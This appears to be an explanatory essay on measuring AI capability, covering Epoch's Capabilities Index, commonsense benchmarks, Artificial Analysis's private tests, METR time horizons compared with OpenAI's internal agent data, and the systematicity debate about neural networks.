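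Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Suppose two companies each release one model a year for three years. Every year, the first company's model is better at mathematics and the second company's is better at coding, but both new models beat all earlier ones at both. From worst to best, the six models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in mathematics and 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 in coding. The rank correlation is 0.83, higher than either of Epoch's medians, even though the two tests rank each year's two models in opposite order.

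Epoch itself points out this problem. Its results for METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, which makes their correlations very uncertain.

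Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor in another way, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar across tests of science, mathematics, programming and games, so a model with a high value on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks. Most of the remaining components accounted for no more variation than one would expect from random numbers.

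The models' ages also affect this result, although Epoch used only benchmarks created since 2023. Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the five most similar models. This probably made the data look more orderly than a full set of real scores would.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch offers two explanations for the common factor, either of which would make benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do many things.

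In the deep world, a high index suggests that the model will also cope with tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it mostly shows that developers have worked hard on the kinds of task in the index, and progress would continue only as long as they could afford to keep adding skills one at a time.

AI has produced examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned from loosely selected web text and beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

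Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied that many small, independent abilities would produce the same correlations if each test drew on a broad mixture of them. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers don't need to take a side in this dispute. They propose measuring generality directly, as a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks, along with how steadily its success falls as tasks get harder. They point out that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

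Their approach is sensible for choosing a model to do known kinds of work. It is less helpful for predicting how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks, because someone has to decide which tasks go into the average. The result extends to other tasks only if something connects them to the ones included, and the deep and contingent explanations disagree about whether anything does.

### Claudiness

Epoch found one clue in the second component, which is constructed to be uncorrelated with the first. It gives positive weights to tests where a model operates a computer, does office work or builds a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. An Epoch researcher thought it meant "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague said it was simply Claude. Anthropic made the five models with the highest values,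 and OpenAI made the five with the lowest.

In the deep world, work on programming agents should have made Claude equally strong in advanced mathematics. Epoch therefore treats this "Claudiness" as some evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the component was only borderline significant, and a common ability could explain most of a model's performance even if companies also improved some skills separately.

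Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence. If training on a few subjects improved everything else, developers would have less reason to buy this data. But a company might also buy it because training on it improves performance in other areas too.

A more direct test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model had trained on it, and see whether its scores follow the common factor. If they did not, models that lead on other benchmarks would fall behind weaker ones. Low scores alone would not show a departure from the common factor, because the formula can fit them by giving the benchmark a high difficulty. But nobody outside the companies knows which tasks are unusual for a model.

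### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments can distinguish the two worlds better than correlations can, because the experimenter chooses what the model is trained on. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) first compared more than 20 publicly available models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other fields. But these models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so the researchers also trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone.

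The result depended on the training method. Versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of task, while versions that learned to copy worked solutions often got worse at them. So practice in mathematics can help with other subjects, as the deep explanation predicts, but a higher mathematics score doesn't guarantee improvement elsewhere.

Transfer also varies between more similar tasks. Jiang and Zhai's small model applied what it had practiced to new wordings only after reinforcement learning, and in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, practice on one benchmark didn't help Olmo 3 with a related one.

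All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and transfer may increase with size. The experiments also can't show how far the benefits extend. A model that learns to check its work during mathematics practice might do better in physics and programming, where checking also helps. That would raise its scores on many benchmarks without making it better at tasks such as judging whether a customer is being sarcastic.

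### Do commonsense scores predict anything else?

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as identifying a character's mistaken belief, recognising sarcasm, or understanding that "some of the pupils passed" usually means that not all did. If the benchmarks measure common sense, the models that do best on them should also do best on the other tasks.

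The benchmarks clearly predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks: the one about mistaken beliefs and TRIP, which tests whether models can tell if a sequence of physical events makes sense. On the task about what "some" implies, several correlations were negative under one of the two scoring methods. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed by six places from its rank on another task. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference for 23 models would be between seven and eight places, so by this measure the benchmark rankings were only slightly better than chance.

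Gevers and Daelemans also asked whether the correlations reflected common sense or just the general quality of a model. After they adjusted for each model's size, family, and scores on tests of grammar, science and mathematics, no correlation remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models and so many adjustments, the study could easily have missed a real effect. In a different analysis, they used five families of models to predict the results of a sixth. Adding the commonsense scores greatly improved the predictions for mistaken beliefs and TRIP, so the scores contain some useful information.

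These results don't fit either of Epoch's explanations neatly. If one ability governed everything, the benchmarks should have predicted more of the tasks, especially since the models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a range that wide would normally raise correlations. If common sense consisted of separate skills that matched the benchmarks' names, a test of social understanding should have predicted social tasks best, but overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks from the same area than with tasks from different areas.

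Poor measurement may explain some of this. One of the emotional tasks had just 31 questions, so a model that should get half of them right would often score 9 points too high or too low. The models also picked whichever answer they rated most probable, without writing any reasoning. None was nearly as capable as the leading models of 2026, which might show more consistent common sense.

Researchers had already published cleaned-up or reworded versions of all four benchmarks, but these predicted the other tasks no better than the originals. For example, scores on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the task about mistaken beliefs, compared with 0.35 for its reworded version.

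### A scale without a natural unit

Even if a single ability did explain the scores, the index might not measure it in equal steps. Epoch AI calls the scale linear in its *FAQ* and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nothing in the data justifies this. If you get 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and a friend gets 4, you are probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that you are 50% better. The index uses a more sophisticated calculation, but the distances between its scores still depend on the curve that Epoch chose.

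Epoch uses the logistic curve by convention, and other S-shaped curves, such as one based on the normal distribution (the bell curve), can fit benchmark data about as well. The step from 10% to 20% is about 14% larger than the step from 2% to 4% on the logistic scale, and about 45% larger on the normal scale. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but they differ in how much larger they make the step from 10% to 20%, and we can't tell from the scores which scale is right.

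Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since most reasonable curves give a similar overall picture. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers design new tests to separate the models of the day. The calculation can allow for this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. If that assumption is wrong, a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Lewis suspects that this contributed to the faster growth many people saw in the index from 2024.

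The index also has little data compared with tests for people. An exam's question bank may contain hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. According to Lewis, the index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have taken only a minority of the tests. A model's value can also depend on how the index is calculated. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an independent recalculation that adds human test-takers, drops eight benchmarks that people find easy, and treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. Epoch instead uses a model's best score on each benchmark, so the two versions give the same model different values.

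Lewis is right that we can't use the index to determine whether AI is halfway to human ability, or whether two ten-point rises represent equal gains in ability. But his objection matters less for some forecasts. If the index has risen steadily for years, a forecaster may be able to predict next year's index, and from it next year's benchmark scores, without knowing what a point means. They would still need a reason to expect the trend to continue and a way to connect those scores to the abilities they care about.

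### When Artificial Analysis hid most of its questions

Epoch acknowledges that a company can raise its score on the index by optimizing for the benchmarks. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, began moving its Intelligence Index towards private tests in September, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. This index is a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5, released on 28 October, put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

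The largest effect was on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version and 12 points behind in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models that people could download scored 32. The leading closed models remained close together. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the top three scores were 59, 58 and 57 after Google released Gemini 4 Carbon.

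IT之家 concluded that the new version had removed points that models gained from practice on public questions. That may be partly true, but Artificial Analysis also changed the tasks when it hid the questions. Version 5 gives more weight to long practical jobs, such as modifying real software projects, and the closed models may be better at these.

Two of the individual results also make the private questions look less important. IT之家 singles out HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science for their especially wide gaps. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. But secrecy can't directly explain a gap on a public test, and the methodology page of Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond as not private. Terminal-Bench-Science apparently isn't private either.

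Version 5 also spreads scores out more in general. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest reasoning settings grew from 20 points to 29, although both settings use the same model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference doubled to 20. This wider spread probably explains some of the growth in the gap between open and closed models, but that gap quadrupled, so the spread is unlikely to explain all of it.

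Kimi's results are better evidence for the contingent world than for widespread cheating. It led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general computer work, but scored about half as high as Astra on the scientific version. To find out how much keeping questions private affected the scores, Artificial Analysis would have to test the same models on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

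## METR's time horizon compared with work inside AI companies

Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index have no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead rates models by how long their tasks take people. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If the measure carries over to ordinary work, a model with a one-day horizon should complete about half of the day-long jobs it is given. This can be roughly checked against figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI completes tasks for their own staff.

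### From task times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They first timed people with relevant expertise on each task. Models then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can usually check the result.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with the same S-shape as the curves behind Epoch's index. The curve predicts success from the logarithm of the time humans need for a task, so going from one minute to two is as large a step as going from four hours to eight. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

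In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that a time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which METR's David Rein discusses as "4 hours and 50 minutes" in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve:

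1. At 50%, the odds of success are 1 to 1. At 80%, they are 4 to 1.
2. Going from 27 minutes to 289 multiplies the length by 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings.
3. The odds therefore fall by a factor of 4 over 3.42 doublings, or by about 1.5 for each doubling. In log-odds, the slope is ln 4 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.

| Time the task takes people | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
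| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is very flat. Opus 4.5's predicted success rate falls only from 96% on a task that takes a person one minute to 22% on one that takes a 40-hour working week, which is 2,400 times as long. If errors accumulated at a steady rate, as in the Tower of Hanoi calculation, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes and the chance of finishing the 40-hour task about 0.3%. So task length is only a loose guide to whether Opus 4.5 will succeed. It fails some short tasks and would probably complete some very long ones.

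METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that slope and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 58 minutes instead of 27. METR considers horizons meaningless for a benchmark if most models have slopes below 0.25, because the time humans need for a task is then too weak a predictor of whether a model will succeed.

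The choice between 50% and 80% can also change the apparent pace of progress. GPT-5, released a few months before Opus 4.5, had horizons of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives a slope of about 0.56 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by two minutes.

Sometimes the curve doesn't fit the results well. *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours. The model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. *How to game the METR plot* also criticizes people for drawing conclusions about AGI from just 14 samples. One of the original METR paper's main authors agrees that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

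### When the tasks became too short

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, reported that the best models in March 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than 4 minutes and rarely succeeded on tasks that took them more than about 4 hours. Time horizons then grew about sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months.

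At that rate METR soon needed longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but within weeks this was too small as well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, a few results determine where the curve crosses 50%. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

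Very long tasks also pose a problem that better measurement won't solve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR requires models to reach a fixed success rate without knowing whether people could reach it. If half of the skilled people who attempted a difficult two-month project failed, a model that also failed half the time would match them, and requiring it to succeed 80% of the time would hold it to a higher standard than those people met.

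METR published its next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new collection includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Horizons doubled at almost exactly the same pace in 2025.

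### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents in their daily work between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, without timing anyone doing the same work. Success rates generally rose, but someone had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

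OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026, extended the figures to October. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says the agents now complete nearly half of the shorter tasks "on their own".

The rates vary widely between kinds of work. This table combines OpenAI's figures with others from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

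| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Some of these successes may also be less than they seem, since Udinmwen reports that researchers found errors in work that looked finished.

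Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covered only one period. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and it had METR redact much of the evidence in a November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used the companies' data to estimate the length of task that their agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He also estimated this length from the models' benchmark results. METR had not measured the newest models, so he used a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the estimates from the companies' data.

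Naam concludes that the famous charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He doesn't accuse METR of bad faith, and he notes that its staff knew about much of the problem. He says the charts mislead because benchmark designers need tasks with a clear pass or fail, while the work people do is messier.

However, the nine-hour figure is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which would give gaps of 15-fold and 27-fold. Using that figure isn't entirely fair to Naam either, because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October. But it shows that a good part of the 33-fold gap comes from the rule of thumb.

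### Whose hours, and which requests

METR and OpenAI may also be basing their task times on different kinds of workers. METR's testers were skilled but mostly new to the particular project, and a researcher who wrote the code might fix it up to ten times faster, according to estimates Naam mentions. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who knows the project, a ten-hour METR task might count as one hour at OpenAI. Correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to 3.3 and the 41-fold gap to 4.1. However, ten is the top of the range, and OpenAI's September report doesn't specify whose time it estimated.

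Work inside AI companies also includes requests that nobody could satisfy. Benchmark tasks are checked to make sure they have a solution and complete instructions, but a researcher might type "find out why the loss jumped last night" when the logs that would explain it no longer exist.

Such requests matter a great deal because the curve is so flat. OpenAI's two October figures, 46% and 35%, are for task lengths one doubling apart and imply a slope of 0.46, close to that of Opus 4.5. If one request in ten is hopeless and the agent succeeds on 80% of the others, its overall success rate is 72%. On OpenAI's curve, a drop from 80% to 72% corresponds to almost a doubling in task length, so the hopeless requests would nearly halve the 80% horizon.

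Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so his 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own data would give. His adjustment may be too small, but it would have to be very wrong to explain the whole 33-fold gap. On the same slope, nearly two-thirds of the nine-hour requests would have to be impossible for the agents to complete. If knowing the project makes people ten times as fast, impossible requests would need to make up only about a fifth of those of roughly an hour, which seems high but not absurd.

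The mix of work also matters. Agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time and at writing code to serve models 25% of the time. On OpenAI's curve, success drops by that much when a task gets about 39 times longer. The comparison is rough because monitoring jobs may be shorter. Still, the gap between two kinds of work in the same company may be as large as the one Naam found between benchmarks and companies. If so, a single horizon for "real work" would depend heavily on which jobs were sampled.

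Other differences make the gap look too small. METR's models work without help, while a researcher could step in to help OpenAI's agents, at least in the September data. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also removes some of the messiest tasks. People also tend to give an assistant tasks they expect it to do well.

The gap is therefore real, but its size is very uncertain. A horizon of one week does not mean that an AI system will complete half of the week-long jobs in an office. The measure was never meant to predict that, but it is easy to misread this way because it is expressed in units of time.

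### Is the gap growing?

Naam also claims that the gap is widening. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the best-known forecasts would suggest. The widening matters more for predictions than the gap's size, because a constant 32-fold gap would put work inside companies only five doublings behind benchmarks, or about a year and a half at the recent pace.

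OpenAI's published rates allow a crude check. The table is based on a logistic curve through two points, one for each group of tasks, with every task in a group assumed to have a length in the middle of that group's range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| OpenAI's own tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
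| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by coincidence, because he adjusted his upwards and this calculation has no adjustment. Extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour is also risky. The pattern is more informative than the exact values. The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

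The same thing happened between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks, where every attempt had the same instructions and checker. So slow growth in the 80% horizon doesn't have to come from the messiness of office work. Models have sometimes improved more on long tasks than on the short ones they kept failing, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and slows growth in the 80% horizon.

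Neither set of company figures follows a fixed group of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and choose their requests accordingly, success rates will rise even if the models stay the same, a possibility that The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also raises. But people also attempt harder tasks once the easy ones work, which would hide real progress. In September OpenAI said that staff were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Without knowing which effect is stronger, we can't tell whether the company figures overstate or understate the improvement. Giving each new model the same hundred old requests would remove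 much of this uncertainty.

Whether 80% is the right level depends on the consequences of a failure. A researcher who can spot a bad result in two minutes gains a lot from an agent that succeeds at three-hour jobs half the time. This may be why 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal survey preferred the company's latest model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. For work that nobody checks, such as changes an agent makes to a live system overnight, even 80% would be far too low.

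### Work that a program can't grade

More broadly, Naam argues that tasks with an automatic pass or fail differ from most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had made a similar objection to METR's tasks. METR tested this in its November update by including tasks that depend on judgement.

In one of the new tasks, models designed new ways of evaluating AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

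These results are stronger evidence than the company data that skill at checkable tasks doesn't fully carry over to other work, because METR chose the tasks and gave them to the same models that did well on long software jobs. They also agree with interviews in which OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely. But two tasks are a small sample, and designing a useful evaluation is hard for people too. It would help to know how many designs by newly hired researchers METR's staff would have considered useful without knowing who wrote them.

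A clear numerical score doesn't guarantee usable work either. METR had tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest where volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a recent record-holding version and up to $10,000 each to make it faster.

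GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to succeed, but closer checks showed their gains were random noise. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so anyone who tries fifty useless changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to have found an improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though he found many unoriginal.

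METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to gain each 1% of speed, which costs around $2,500. By that standard, the best models were worth paying for only on budgets up to about $3,300. The volunteers weren't efficient either. In interviews, two of the most active said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

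## Systematicity: whether a neural network can represent logical structure

Scores and time horizons measure what AI systems do. A much older debate is about what internal structure a system needs to reason, and whether neural networks can have it. Neural networks, which include all of today's language models, are programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor (not the Fodor who criticized benchmarks) and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against such networks as models of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their opponents, the connectionists, held that thinking consists of activity spreading through a network and not of operations on symbols. The core of the argument goes like this:

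1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Nobody knows their native language in this way.
3. Symbol systems explain it. If a thought consists of parts, such as "John", "loves" and "the girl", and a rule for combining them, then the same parts and the same rule also produce the reverse thought.
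4. Networks don't explain it. If one unit stands for the whole thought that John loves the girl, the network may or may not have another unit for the reverse. Either network is equally easy to build.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts. They did not object to the idea that networks in the brain implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a spreadsheet, but psychologists would then still need to study the symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), which disputes the argument, calls the resulting dilemma potentially devastating. A network without structured representations can't account for much of thought, and a network with them seems only to implement the theory it was meant to replace.

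The argument also applies to inference. Someone who hears that John and Mary went to the store can conclude that John went, and can do the same if the sentence names three or four people. A mind that could do this with two names and with four, but not with three, would be very odd. A network with a separate unit for each sentence could have such a gap.

### Who loves whom

The sentence "Ann loves Bill" has two roles, lover and beloved. To represent it, a system must assign Ann to the first and Bill to the second. Researchers call this *variable binding* because it resembles setting *x* = Ann and *y* = Bill in "*x* loves *y*". A network that only switches on its units for Ann, Bill and loving hasn't done this, since "Bill loves Ann" would switch on the same three units.

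One way for a network to distinguish "Ann loves Bill" from "Bill loves Ann" is to have one unit for Ann-as-lover and another for Bill-as-beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that Ann-as-lover then has no more connection to Ann-as-beloved than to any other unit. A network could have one without the other, so it could represent "Ann loves Bill" but not "Bill loves Ann".

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, proposed binding names to roles by multiplication, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Each name and each role is a list of numbers. Say that Ann is (1, 2), Bill is (3, 1), lover is (1, 1) and beloved is (1, −1). To bind Ann to the role of lover, the network multiplies each of Ann's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a small grid called a tensor product. It does the same for Bill and beloved, then adds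 the two grids. (The example leaves out the verb.)

| | Ann × lover | Bill × beloved | Sum: "Ann loves Bill" | "Bill loves Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 | 4, 2 |
| Second row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |

Adding the two numbers in each row of the sum and halving the result gives the lover, which in "Ann loves Bill" is (1, 2), or Ann. Subtracting the second number from the first and halving gives the beloved, (3, 1), or Bill. The network can recover Ann even though no single number in the sum stands for her, and the same method works for any name in either role. A network that can store "Ann loves Bill" this way can therefore also store "Bill loves Ann".

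Smolensky had shown that a network can have structured representations. But he agreed that a symbol system is systematic almost automatically, while making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity. In his scheme, a network is systematic because its designer chose to multiply the vectors for names by the vectors for roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn could call this an implementation of a symbol system.

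### Is the argument fair to networks?

Some critics rejected the fourth premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure couldn't be the main disagreement. Others doubted that people are as systematic as the first premise requires.

Aizawa argued against the third premise, according to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A symbol system can be unsystematic, because having parts does not guarantee that it can recombine them in every way. For example, someone could program a system that has the words "John", "Mary" and "loves" to write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John".

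Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but reply that such a program needs an extra rule to exclude the second sentence, so symbol systems are systematic by default and networks aren't. This seems right, but it weakens the argument, which no longer rules out systematic networks or unsystematic symbol systems. What a trained network does by default depends on its training as well as its design, and researchers can test that.

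### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The networks learned to translate commands into actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes a left turn followed by a jump. The command language, SCAN, has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and trained each one five times. The table gives the best design's average for each test.

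| Commands kept out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations that use "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations that use "jump" | 1.2% |

The last row is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. A person trained this way could immediately follow the command "jump twice", but the networks almost never got such commands right. They did much better with "turn left", probably because they had seen left turns as part of longer sequences, in commands such as "walk left". Even then, one network that handled "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left".

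Perhaps the training data contained too little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining "jump" combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalize, but they needed many examples to do so, whereas a person would need none.

Researchers disagreed about how much this showed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks, another common design, did better. However, their errors followed no pattern, so they had apparently not mastered any of the rules.

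### Practice with many small languages

Six years later, the same two researchers reported success. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but trained it differently, with a method called meta-learning for compositionality.

Each training exercise used a different made-up language. The network received some phrases with their meanings, plus a new phrase to translate. For example, if "fep" means a red disc, "fep blicket" means three red discs and "wif" means a blue disc, then "wif blicket" should mean three blue discs. The next exercise might use "blicket" for a colour, so remembering earlier answers did not help. The network had to work out each language from the examples provided, and at test time it had to do so with fixed weights.

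Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples from one such language and asked them to translate 10 new phrases. People gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The best-trained version made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. The training deliberately included human-like mistakes at about the human rate, which makes the close match with people less surprising.

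The method also reduced errors on the "jump" test to under 1%. For that test, Lake and Baroni kept changing which word had which meaning during training. This gave the network a strong hint that words of one type are interchangeable, a hint the earlier networks may have lacked.

Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, partly because they argue that the challenge was to explain why minds are systematic, which good test results alone don't do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also argues that the challenge remains unmet.

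Their second objection matters more for judging whether a system will reason correctly. They took a version of the network that had trained only on correct answers and retested it on 100 randomly generated phrases in the original test language, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

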